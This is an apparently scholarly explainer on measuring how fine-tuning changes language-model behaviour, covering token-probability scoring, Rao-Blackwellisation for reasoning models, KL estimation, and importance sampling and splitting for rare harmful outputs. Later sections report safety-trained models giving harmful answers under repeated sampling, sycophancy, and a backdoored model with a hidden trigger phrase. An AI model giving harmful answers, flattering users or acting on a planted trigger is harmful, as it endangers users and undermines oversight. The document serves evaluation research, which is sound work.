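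Renormalised probability and top-ranked accuracy also depend on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely scores on individual questions followed training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the log probability of the correct answer. Renormalising reduced this share to about 40%, and using top-ranked accuracy weakened the relationship further.

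When the options are whole phrases, long ones are at a disadvantage because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. Magnusson and colleagues usually adjust for the number of characters. This may make the ranking fairer, but the adjusted figure is no longer the probability that the model writes the answer. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata, 2026) instead uses candidate answers that all have the same number of tokens. It scores the complete answers because first-token probabilities often don't match what a model goes on to write.

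### When the first token is not the answer

Chat models often start with a phrase such as "Sure", or refuse to answer, but the letters A to D still have a small probability as the first token. A scoring program can therefore always produce a result. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the most probable letter with the written answer for six chat models. On opinion questions, Llama 2 7B's most probable letter differed from its written answer up to 66% of the time. The table shows some of the paper's results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

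| Model | Letter and text disagree | Accuracy by first token | Accuracy by text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |

First-token probabilities and written answers can give similar accuracy even when they disagree on many individual questions, as the Mistral row shows. Refusals caused some of the disagreement. Llama 2 7B refused every question about moral scenarios, so it failed that whole subject when scored on its written answers, but not when scored on its first token. Where the two disagreed, *Look at the Text* (2024) found that the written answers were less sensitive to changes in the prompt.

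The first token of a reply can be a valid option letter without being the model's answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C". The paper's remedy is for the evaluator to begin the model's reply with an answer stem, a phrase such as "The correct option is:". With a stem, Gemma-2-9B's first-token score on MMLU rose from 33.9% to 72.1%, while Qwen-2-7B's rose only from 68.9% to 69.1%.

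Fine-tuning that merely taught the Gemma model to begin its answer with a letter might have raised its score without a stem by more than 30 points, with no gain in knowledge. A stem makes such false gains less likely, but it also changes the prompt. The score then describes how the model answers after the stem, which may differ from how it answers users. A stem can also lower the score, as it did for Gemma-7B on a test of moral decisions, from 77.5% to 64.3%.

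Newer models have the same problem. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a prompt that quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and then asked how many of 100 readers would get it right. The allowed replies were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. In one example, Qwen3-4B gave A a probability of almost exactly 1 as the first token, and the five numbers a combined probability of about 5 in a trillion. The model answered the quoted question first and gave its forecast on the next line.

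Renormalising those five tiny probabilities still produces a normal-looking forecast. For three Qwen3 models, a question that the reader answered correctly had a higher forecast than one answered wrongly 49% of the time on average, which is no better than chance. Adding an answer stem raised this to 62%. Guo and colleagues tested the prompt on nine models, including versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Phi-3. In every model, the allowed replies typically held less than half of the probability without a stem and more than half with one.

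A renormalised score can still be useful when the total is low. In another experiment, Guo and colleagues had Qwen3 models judge whether their own answers to trivia questions were true. "True" and "False" together had almost none of the probability, yet the renormalised score ranked correct answers above wrong ones 86% of the time. Such a score can help sort answers, but it is not an estimate of p_i.

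Spaces cause subtler errors. In the same experiments, Mistral and Falcon often produced a space first, because their prompt formats left one out. With Phi-3, all five numbers started with the same token, so the first token could not distinguish them. Guo and colleagues cite *Mind the Gap* (2025), which reported that accuracy changed by up to 11% depending only on how the evaluator handled the space before the answer letter. They recommend tokenizing each option as a continuation of the full prompt and checking that the first tokens differ.

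### Conditions for an unbiased score

Token probabilities give expected correctness without bias if the following hold for both models:

- The evaluator uses the same prompt, temperature and top-p threshold as in the intended use.
- The scored answers include everything the grader would accept, apart from a negligible remainder.
- The probability of each answer includes the probability of stopping, unless the grader ignores later text.
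- The score is the correct-option probability, without renormalising or ranking, unless software restricts the model to the listed options.
- The model answers directly. By default, Qwen3-0.6B starts with a marker that opens its reasoning with probability 0.9997, which leaves almost nothing for a direct answer (the next section covers such models).

The result is exact only for that prompt. When Wasson and colleagues swapped the order of the two situations, the ranking of moral principles, or the way the choices failed to form one, changed in 26 of 30 sets of questions. Returned probabilities can also fluctuate slightly, which a later section covers.

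The evaluator can measure how much probability falls outside the scored answers by adding up the probabilities of all the scored answers, right and wrong. If they total 99.5% for each model, the measured change is off by at most 0.5 points. If they total 60%, it could be off by up to 40 points.

Sampling a few answers is still worthwhile because it can reveal errors in the calculation. Ansari recommends doing this in at least one setting for every model. In the running example, ten generations per question would give sampled accuracy a standard error of 1.6 points, so a gap of more than about 3 points between sampled and calculated accuracy would suggest a mistake. This check would take less than a quarter of the generations the full comparison needs.

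## What if the model reasons before it answers?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which prevents an evaluator from calculating p_i exactly. The answer may still be a single letter, but its probability depends on the reasoning before it, and a model can reason about one question in a huge number of ways. Write P(z) for the probability of a particular reasoning text z, and q(z) for the probability of a correct answer after it. Then

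p_i = sum of P(z) × q(z) over every reasoning text the model could write

A text with just 100 places where the model might choose between two tokens has 2^100 possible versions, or about 10^30, so nobody can add up the probabilities of them all.

Forcing the model to answer at once gives its expected correctness without reasoning, which fine-tuning may change by a different amount than its correctness with reasoning. Letting it reason greedily and then reading the answer's probability gives q(z) for only one text, and that value may be far from the average. Miller therefore recommends token probabilities only for tests without reasoning, and repeated sampling for the rest. When the model does reason, an evaluator can still calculate part of the result exactly.

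### Sampling only the reasoning

The method has three steps:

1. Let the model reason at the intended sampling settings, and stop it where the final answer would begin.
2. Append the correct answer and run the model once over the whole text to get q(z). If the grader accepts several answers, add up their probabilities, as for short answers without reasoning.
3. Repeat this for K reasoning texts and average the K values of q(z).

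Suppose the correct answer is 17, and the model gives it probabilities of 0.95, 0.80, 0.10 and 0.55 after four sampled reasoning texts. The estimate of p_i is the average, 0.60. Its standard error, calculated from the spread of the four values, is about 19 percentage points. If the evaluator had instead sampled and graded one answer after each text, the estimate could have been anywhere from 0 to 100%, with a standard error of about 26 percentage points.

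This is a case of Rao-Blackwellisation, which means replacing a random outcome by its exact conditional average. To see why it works, let X be the grade of one sampled answer, 1 or 0. After a given reasoning text, the average of X is q(z). Averaged over all reasoning texts, q(z) therefore equals the average of X, which is p_i, so the method is unbiased. The law of total variance, which earlier separated generation noise from question noise, also splits generation noise itself (with p short for p_i):

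p(1 − p) = average of q(z)(1 − q(z)) + variance of q(z)

The first term on the right comes from sampling the final answer, and the second from sampling the reasoning. A graded answer contains both kinds of noise, but q(z) contains only the second. Since q(z) lies between 0 and 1, the first term cannot be negative, so the method is never noisier than grading the same number of sampled answers.

### The saving depends on what the reasoning leaves open

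The method removes the noise from the last step, which is nearly all the noise if the reasoning leaves the answer almost as uncertain as before, but little of it if the reasoning settles the answer. The table applies this to the running example, which needs 44 graded generations per question from each model. It assumes that the probability of the correct answer after reasoning always takes one of two values, and that fine-tuning makes the higher value slightly more common.

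| Probability of the correct answer after reasoning | Variance removed at p = 0.5 | Reasoning texts needed per question |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 or 0.4 | 96% | 2 |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 36% | 28 |
| 0.99 or 0.01 | 4% | 42 |
| 1 or 0 | none | 44 |

Real models seem to be closer to the bottom of the table. *Multiple Choice Questions* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on the MMLU questions twice, asking once for only a letter and once for step-by-step reasoning first. On average, every model gave its chosen option a higher probability after reasoning, and many of the probabilities were close to 1. The increase was larger for wrong answers than for right ones. In one example, a model reasoned coherently to a wrong option and gave it a probability of 94%, compared with over 99% for the right option after correct reasoning. If half of the reasoning texts for a question led to the wrong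 option and half to the right one, with these same probabilities, the method would remove at most 13% of the variance.

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, found the same pattern in models that answer questions about images. They call it implicit answer conditioning. The model commits to a conclusion during its reasoning, and its answer then mostly repeats that conclusion. In one case the correct length was 2 inches, but the probability of "3 inches" rose sharply as the reasoning approached that conclusion. The pattern was stronger in a version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained to reason than in the ordinary version prompted to reason.

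Both groups warn against treating the probability of the chosen answer as a sign that it is right. This overconfidence does not bias the estimate of p_i, which uses the probability of the correct answer, whichever answer the model chose. A text that leads confidently to a wrong answer has a q(z) near 0. But the overconfidence means that most of the generation noise comes from the reasoning. This fits another result from Welch and colleagues, who found that agreement among ten sampled answers, each with its own reasoning, still reliably indicated whether an answer was correct when token probabilities did not.

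If a model's reasoning nearly always determines its answer, an evaluator should therefore plan on about as many generations as the ordinary formulas require. Grading sampled answers may even be better, because a 4% saving isn't worth the risk that the scored answers leave out an accepted wording.

An evaluator can run a small pilot to estimate how much the method would save on one question. The evaluator samples two final answers after each reasoning text, then measures how often grades differ between answers that follow the same text and between answers that follow different texts. The first rate divided by the second is the share of the variance that the method would remove. If grades differ 2% of the time after the same text and 50% of the time after different texts, the method would remove 4% of the variance.

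The evaluator can save even more generations when the original model answers directly and fine-tuning teaches it to reason. The evaluator can then calculate the original model's score exactly, so the running example needs only 22 generations per question, all from the fine-tuned model.

### Using the answer's probability as a training reward

The same calculation can replace the grader during training. In ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the reward is the grader's score, 1 or 0. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces VeriFree, a method that samples only the reasoning, appends the reference answer, and uses that answer's probability as the reward. VeriFree is designed for subjects such as law and chemistry, where a simple program often cannot check an answer.

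The VeriFree paper proves a similar result for the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the weights. If exactly one string counts as correct, VeriFree's gradient estimate has the same average as the one based on grades, and its variance is no higher. The proof is the one given above, with the gradient in place of the grade. It does not establish how large the reduction in variance is, and the reduction will be small here too if the reasoning has already settled the answer.

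In experiments by Zhou, Liu and colleagues, VeriFree reached higher accuracy in fewer training steps than a method that used a second language model as the checker. With a model of 8 billion parameters, VeriFree's final MMLU-Pro score was 67.2% and the other method's was 65.9%. With a model of 1.7 billion, the scores were 46.9% and 47.0%. They attribute the faster learning to lower gradient variance. That is plausible, but the experiments are better evidence that VeriFree works than that lower variance is the reason, because they infer the reason from the accuracy curves and the two methods differed in other ways. For example, the second model could mark answers wrongly, and the other method also penalised answers with the wrong format or length.

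They also ran into two problems that matter for evaluation. One is where to cut the text before appending an answer. The characters just before the answer can form different tokens depending on what follows, so an appended answer may not match the tokens the model would have produced. Training became unstable when they cut at the end of the tag that introduces the answer, and cutting one character earlier, before the tag's closing bracket, solved this.

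The other problem is that the correct answer to many questions can be written in several ways. VeriFree scores a single reference answer, and its training data contained only answers shorter than seven tokens. Adding equivalent answers to a set of mathematics problems improved the trained model slightly. Leaving out equivalent answers can do more harm in a before-and-after comparison. Suppose a model, after reasoning, writes "8/5" with probability 50% and "1.6" with probability 40%, and fine-tuning changes these to 20% and 75%. The probability of a correct answer rises from 90% to 95%, but the probability of the reference answer "8/5" falls by 30 percentage points.

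Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, found rewards based on the product of the answer's token probabilities too noisy and too sensitive to small differences such as synonyms, so they use the average instead. For an answer whose three tokens have probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, the product is 0.0063 and the average is 0.54. If the first probability rises to 0.05, the product becomes five times as large, while the average rises to 0.55. Their finding does not contradict the theorem, which compares the answer's probability with a grader that accepts only that exact string.

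With this reward, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 53.6% on seven tests, compared with 49.4% for the paper's own reproduction of VeriFree. But a good training reward can be a poor measure of accuracy. In the example, the averaged score is 54% even though the model would write the answer less than 1% of the time.

When a question has too many correct wordings to list, an evaluator can sample several short answers after each reasoning text and grade them all. Sampling four answers per text instead of one removes three quarters of the variance that comes from sampling the answer, and it adds little computation if the reasoning is much longer than the answer. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) uses this kind of estimate in training and reports that, when many answers are correct, its worst-case variance is much lower than that of an estimate based on the likelihoods of correct answers.

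### How far has fine-tuning moved the model?

Rao-Blackwellisation can also help measure how much fine-tuning has changed the output distribution as a whole. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL divergence = average of [log P_after(y) − log P_before(y)] over texts y written by the fine-tuned model

The KL divergence is zero if each text has the same probability under both models, and positive otherwise. It is large when the fine-tuned model often writes texts that the original would rarely write. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences, developers penalise a high KL divergence from the original model. This helps to keep the text fluent and stops training from optimising for reward alone.

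Evaluators usually estimate KL divergence by sampling texts from the fine-tuned model and averaging the differences in log probability. Suppose fine-tuning changes the probabilities of two one-token answers from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.4. The KL divergence is 0.020, but a single sample gives either +0.18 or −0.22. The evaluator would need about 100 samples just to make the standard error as small as the KL divergence. Calculating the KL divergence directly from the probabilities of both tokens avoids sampling error.

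*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) extends this to longer texts. Its method is to sample a text from the fine-tuned model, calculate the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities at each position, and add up the results. The estimate is unbiased and, unlike the ordinary one, can never be negative. It requires both models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary, but the models compute these anyway when they score the text.

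One test of the method used a GPT-2 model before and after it was fine-tuned to write positive film reviews. The KL divergence averaged 6.76 over 512 prompts, which means that a typical review was hundreds of times more probable after fine-tuning than before. With one sample per prompt, the new estimator had a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with 0.16 for the ordinary one, so it needed about half as many samples for the same precision. With ten samples per prompt, the standard deviations were 0.03 and 0.05. Another common estimator, also designed never to be negative, had a standard deviation of 2.54 with one sample per prompt.

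Amini and colleagues also used both methods during training. Over five runs each, the new method gave steadier rewards and KL divergences. They then trained 18 models with each method, varying the strength of the penalty. The new method produced 76% of the models with the best trade-offs between high reward and low KL divergence.

*Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) estimates entropy the same way. Entropy is the average of −log P(y) over texts the model writes, and it measures how widely the model spreads its probability. Ahmed and Singh sample a few continuations of a text and add up the exact entropy of the next token at each position. Two to four continuations were enough for a very precise estimate. However, they looked only a few tokens ahead, and whole answers can differ much more than short continuations do.

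The token-by-token method can have a higher variance than the ordinary one, although both papers state that it never does. Their claim is true for each token separately, but not always for the sum. Suppose a model writes A, BC or BD, each with probability 1/3. The ordinary entropy estimate is log 3, or 1.10, whichever text the model writes, so one sample gives the exact answer. The token-by-token estimate is 0.64 for the first token, plus 0.69 if that token is B. The total is 0.64 for A and 1.33 for BC or BD, which is right on average but noisier. The same can happen with KL divergence, although the GPT-2 experiment suggests that the method usually helps in practice. Rao-Blackwellised accuracy does not have this problem, because it replaces only one random step, the choice of the final answer.

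### Redrawing parts of an answer

Another way to get more from each generation is to change a few of its tokens. In *Probabilistic Programs of Thought*, Garg, Geh and colleagues have a model solve problems by writing short programs, and they store its token probabilities as it writes. They then redraw only the digits and operators from these probabilities, without running the model again.

One example problem asks for the size of the smallest group when 200 students split into two equal groups and a third with 10 fewer students. The model's program incorrectly calculates (200 − 10)/3, but redrawing one digit gives the correct calculation, (200 − 20)/3 = 60. On GSM8K, 8 programs plus their redrawn versions solved about as many problems as 20 programs without redrawing, counting a problem as solved if any program was right.

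This method helps find a correct solution, but it can't replace 20 generations when estimating expected correctness, because all versions of a program share most of their tokens and so are not independent. It also leaves the later tokens unchanged, although the model might have continued differently after a different digit. Garg and colleagues prove that the redrawn programs follow the model's own distribution in the long run only if the redrawn tokens have no influence on later ones. In the GSM8K experiment, they also excluded exact copies of the original program, which lowers the share of correct programs whenever the original was right.

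## How can a change in a rare behaviour be measured?

Fine-tuning can change how often a model does something it almost never does, such as giving dangerous advice. To measure this, evaluators grade each answer on whether it shows the behaviour and estimate the rate, which is the probability that one generation shows it. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, they will usually find no cases in an ordinary test. They can reduce the number of generations needed by sampling in a way that makes the behaviour more common and then correcting the estimate for this, but for long answers the corrected estimate can be noisier than one from plain sampling.

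### Plain sampling

If a behaviour has rate r, the chance of seeing no case in K generations is (1 − r)^K, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/K. After 10,000 generations without a case, the evaluator can therefore only say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3 in 10,000. Even if no case appears before or after fine-tuning, the rate could have doubled from 1 to 2 in 10,000.

Detecting that doubling takes about 235,000 generations per model, by the earlier sample-size formula for a fixed set of questions. The evaluator would then expect about 24 cases before fine-tuning and 47 after. Detecting any doubling of a rare behaviour requires about the same number of cases, so a behaviour that starts at 1 in a million needs 23.5 million generations per model. Large increases need far fewer, and a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 takes only about 800 generations per model.

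Grading errors matter more when the behaviour is rare. If a judge model wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless answers, true rates of 1 and 2 in 10,000 become measured rates of about 11 and 12 in 10,000. Telling those apart takes about 1.8 million generations per model.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a small sample can miss. The researchers gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models, sampled 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1, and had a judge model grade the answers. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

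| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B. After 1,000 samples per request, the order reversed.

Such a reversal can happen even if one model has the higher average rate throughout. Suppose model A answers every request harmfully 1 time in 1,000, while model B does so 1 time in 10 on a tenth of the requests and never on the rest. With one answer per request, about 0.1% of requests get a harmful answer from A and 1% from B. With 10,000 answers per request, nearly every request gets at least one harmful answer from A, but only a tenth do from B, even though B's average rate is still ten times as high. The share of requests with at least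 one harmful answer is the right measure of the risk from a user who keeps trying, while the average rate measures how often ordinary use will lead to harm.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling means sampling from one distribution and reweighting the results to estimate an average under another. To measure a rare behaviour in a target model, the evaluator takes these steps:

1. Sample K answers from a different model, the sampling model, in which the behaviour is more common.
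2. Grade each answer y, with h(y) = 1 if it shows the behaviour and 0 if not.
3. Multiply the token probabilities to get the probability of y under each model, and divide one by the other to get the weight, w(y) = P_target(y) / P_sampling(y).
4. Average w(y) × h(y) over the K answers.

The weights undo the change of model. The sampling model writes y with probability P_sampling(y), so the expected value of one term in the average is

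sum over all y of P_sampling(y) × [P_target(y) / P_sampling(y)] × h(y) = sum over all y of P_target(y) × h(y)

P_sampling cancels, leaving the rate in the target model, so the estimate is unbiased. This requires the sampling model to give a nonzero probability to every answer with the behaviour that has a nonzero probability under the target model. Top-p sampling can break this condition because it sets the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero.

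In the best case, importance sampling needs far fewer generations than plain sampling. Suppose the target model can write only one harmful answer, with probability 0.0001, and the sampling model writes it half the time. Each harmful generation then has a weight of 0.0002, and 100 generations from the sampling model give a standard error of 10% of the rate. Plain sampling would need a million generations for the same precision.

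But an estimate that is right on average can still be wrong nearly every time. Suppose the target has two harmful answers, with probabilities 0.00008 and 0.00002, and the sampling model writes them with probabilities 0.5 and 0.0001. About 99% of the time, 100 draws will not include the second answer, and the estimate will average 0.00008, which is 20% below the true rate of 0.0001. In the other 1%, the second answer appears with a weight of 0.2 and raises the estimate to about 20 times the true rate.

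The evaluator can't see this problem in the results, because in a typical run all the harmful draws have the same weight. For this reason, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) warn in *The sample size required in importance sampling* against using the variance of the sampled terms to decide whether an estimate has converged.

### Scoring a new model on old generations

The sampling model can also be the original model. If an evaluator has already collected and graded its answers, weighting each grade by P_new(y) / P_old(y) gives an estimate for the fine-tuned model. This requires one forward pass of each model over each stored answer but no new generations or grades, which is especially useful when people do the grading.

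In the running example, where fine-tuning raises p from 0.50 to 0.53, reweighting could detect the change with about eight old generations if the answers are single tokens, compared with 4,350 from each model by fresh sampling. A correct answer has a weight of 1.06, so the estimated change is 0.06 times the share of old answers that were correct. The evaluator could also skip sampling and read the token probabilities directly. Reweighting would be more useful for long answers, but their weights also reflect changes in phrasing unrelated to correctness.

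Old generations also contain few examples of a rare behaviour. If the original model's rate is 1 in 10,000, then 10,000 stored answers contain about one case, and the estimate for the new model depends on that answer's weight. When fine-tuning has made the behaviour more common, it is better to sample from the new model and reweight its answers to estimate the old model's rate. Answers from a third model, in which the behaviour is more common still, can be used to estimate both rates. The evaluator computes two weights for each answer, one for each version, and the two estimates share some of their noise.

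### Effective sample size

The usual measure of how much information a weighted sample contains is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

According to the textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), the effective sample size equals the number of samples when all the weights are equal and drops towards 1 when one weight dominates. For example, four answers with weights of 1 count as four, but four answers with weights of 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 count as about 1.2.

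The weight of an answer is a product of ratios, one per token, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. Over many tokens, such a sum often roughly follows a bell curve, which makes the weights log-normal. If the log weight has variance v, the share of the sample that remains effective is e^(−v). Suppose the two models' probabilities typically differ by about 10% at each token, which adds 0.01 to the variance, and the differences are independent:

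| Answer length | Variance of the log weight | Effective share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 1 | 37% |
| 400 tokens | 4 | 2% |
| 1,000 tokens | 10 | 0.005% |

When answers are 1,000 tokens long, 10,000 stored answers are no more useful than a single new one. Reweighting can stop being worthwhile at much shorter lengths. If the weights are unrelated to correctness and p is near 0.5, reweighting K stored answers gives a noisier comparison than sampling K new answers from each model once the variance of the log weight exceeds about 0.7.

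The formula is only a rough guide. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) notes that it ignores the quantity being estimated, which may cause a substantial error. In the example with two harmful answers, the harmful draws in a typical run have equal weights, so they look perfectly effective even though one of the two answers is missing from them.

Chatterjee and Diaconis show that calculations based on variance often greatly overestimate how many samples are needed. They prove that when the log weights are concentrated around their average, accurate estimation takes roughly e^D samples, where D is the KL divergence of the target from the sampling model. For the GPT-2 model in the previous section that learned to write positive film reviews, the KL divergence averaged 6.76, so an evaluator would need about 860 of the original model's reviews for a typical prompt before reweighting became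 accurate. For a rare behaviour, D compares the sampling model with only those target answers that show the behaviour. Under plain sampling, e^D is then 1/r, the average number of generations needed to see one case.

*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) describes a method that does not use probability ratios. It applies when an evaluator has human grades for an older model's answers but only ungraded answers from a newer one. An automatic judge grades the new answers, and the evaluator measures the judge's errors by comparing its grades with the human grades on the old answers. The method gives the most weight to errors on old answers whose meaning is close to that of the new ones. In a simulation with a large shift between the two models, nearly all the probability ratios were close to zero, and this method had a much smaller error than methods that relied on them. The method requires a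 new assumption, that the judge makes similar errors on answers with similar meanings.

### How well importance sampling works on language models

Angell and colleagues drew 1,000 answers per request from a related model that gives harmful answers more often, then weighted them to estimate how often the target model would give such answers. The estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 answers drawn directly from the target model. Overall, they report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and say that 500 are enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and made-up facts, and it helped most where these were rarest.

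If the same saving applied to both models in a before-and-after comparison, detecting a doubling from 1 in 10,000 would take about 12,000 to 24,000 generations per model instead of 235,000. The evidence is weakest at such low rates, because the plain-sampling estimates used for comparison are noisy. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 generations, for example, give a 95% interval of about 5 to 18 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues also left out requests for which plain sampling found no harmful answers, so a request with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 could be included only if plain sampling overestimated its rate at least tenfold.

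They also had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each without changing the meaning. Some rewordings changed the estimated rate by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the rate rose from about 1 in a million to 19%. That was the most extreme of the 25 wordings, so it exaggerates the typical effect, but it shows how large question noise can be for rare behaviours. A doubling measured on one wording is therefore weak evidence about the request in general.

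Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated much smaller probabilities in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They built sampling models for more than 300 events in GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2, some with probabilities as low as 1 in a billion, and checked the estimates against independent reference values. When the event was the appearance of a particular token, with a probability between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the computation needed to build the sampling model.

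With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16. That is accurate enough to tell a one-in-a-billion event from a one-in-a-million event, but not to detect a doubling in probability.

These methods require the probability of every sampled token under both models, which commercial services rarely provide. Angell and colleagues tested only single replies from models that do not reason before answering. Reasoning makes texts much longer, which probably makes the weights much less even.

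### Splitting promising answers

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts a technique from molecular simulation to text. The method needs no second model. The target model generates many answers in parallel, pausing at fixed points. At each pause, the method groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in the behaviour, then copies some and drops others so that each group has about the same number. It adjusts the answers' weights to keep each group's total weight the same.

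Suppose there are 100 unfinished answers, each with a weight of 0.01, and 5 of them look suspicious. The method replaces the 5 with 50 copies that share their total weight of 0.05, so each copy has a weight of 0.001. It also reduces the 95 ordinary answers to 50, with a weight of 0.019 each. If 10 of the suspicious copies and none of the other answers show the behaviour once finished, the estimated rate is 10 × 0.001, or 1%.

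Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the answers are grouped, but its precision depends on the grouping. They tested the method with 14,336 samples per run on the small model TinyStories-33M, which gave a children's story a toxic continuation about 1.2 times in 100,000. When they grouped the answers first by the model's internal activity and later by a toxicity score, each sample was worth about 2.2 plain samples. Grouping by the toxicity score alone made each sample worth only 0.4 plain samples, and random grouping only 0.2.

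In the same test, the spread between runs implies that a sample from the method of Angell and colleagues was worth about 0.6 plain samples on this prompt, so importance sampling does not always help. The average of 40 runs came within 1% to 4% of the reference rate for the better groupings, compared with 35% for Angell and colleagues' method. These percentages mean little, because the reference rests on about 13 toxic stories in a million and has a standard error of about 28%.

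A clearer advantage of weighted ensembles is that the evaluator can change the definition of the behaviour after sampling. When Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for toxicity on another story, the reference rate rose from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000. Using the same samples as before, the better-grouped ensembles gave estimates within about 2% of the new rate. Importance sampling gave less than half the new rate, because its samples were concentrated among the most toxic stories.

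Adaptive multilevel splitting breaks a small probability into a product of larger ones. The evaluator scores 1,000 samples by how close they come to the event, keeps the top 10%, replaces the rest with variations of the kept samples that score at least as high as the lowest of them, and repeats. If the samples reach the event after six rounds, the estimate is 0.1 to the sixth power, or 1 in a million. Ideally, this takes about 6,000 samples and has a relative error of about 23%. Plain sampling would need about 18 million samples for the same error. These figures assume that the variations are independent and follow the right distribution, which is difficult to achieve with text.

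*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) therefore varies the numbers inside the model instead of the text. The method fits a distribution to these numbers, so its estimate is unbiased only if the fit is right. Parulekar and Liu tested it on models with one, two and four layers, which are tiny by current standards. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses a similar product of probabilities for events of increasing severity.

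Parulekar and Liu's experiments are based on a problem that Wu and Hilton (2024) introduced in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. The model uses greedy decoding, so the randomness comes only from the input. The aim is to estimate the probability that a random input leads to a particular token, when that probability is between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling over inputs worked best, followed by extrapolation from the model's internal activity, then plain sampling. Parulekar and Liu later found that importance sampling over inputs often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens.

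The same questions arise when many users send different prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from the riskiest prompts in a small test to the riskiest in a much larger set. It partly uses the probability of specific words as a stand-in for the behaviour. The next section covers how well such probabilities track what models write.

### Extrapolating from a related model

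An evaluator can fit a trend instead of using weights. To do this, they mix the target model's next-token scores with those of a related model in which the behaviour is common, and measure the behaviour's rate at several mixing proportions. In experiments with Qwen 3 4B, the logarithm of the rate fell roughly in a straight line as the target's share increased, so extending the line to a share of 100% gave an estimate of the target's rate.

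The experiments used harmful requests that Qwen had refused 100 times out of 100. The task was to pick out those it would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. Extrapolation did this as well as plain sampling did, while using up to 30 times fewer generations, and it did better than importance sampling from the related model.

This saving applies to sorting requests by risk, which is easier than measuring a change in a rate. If the line is off by 0.3 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, the estimated rate is off by a factor of two, which may be as large as the change an evaluator wants to detect. The relationship may also stop being linear where nobody has measured it. Suppose the target reveals private data ten times as often as it insults users, while the related model often insults users but never reveals data. A line fitted to the rate of all harmful answers would mostly reflect the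 insults and could miss about 90% of the target's rate.

### Finding examples without measuring a rate

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between estimating how likely rare events are and exploring what they look like. Evaluators who do not know what fine-tuning has changed need to explore first, because they must define a behaviour before they can grade generations for it.

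Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* measures changes in rare behaviours by exaggerating the difference between two checkpoints. At each token, the method subtracts the original model's scores from the fine-tuned model's, multiplies the difference by a chosen factor, and adds the result to the fine-tuned model's scores. Behaviours that fine-tuning encouraged are more common in text sampled from these new scores.

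| Fine-tuned model | Behaviour | Ordinary sampling | Amplified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, trained on medical advice that was 5% bad | Harmful answer to an unrelated question | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| OLMo 2 1B, after 5% of its reinforcement learning | Complying with a harmful request | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| A model with a hidden trigger phrase | Triggered response without the trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

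The OLMo result was an early warning, because by the end of training the model complied with the request 1 time in 100 without amplification.

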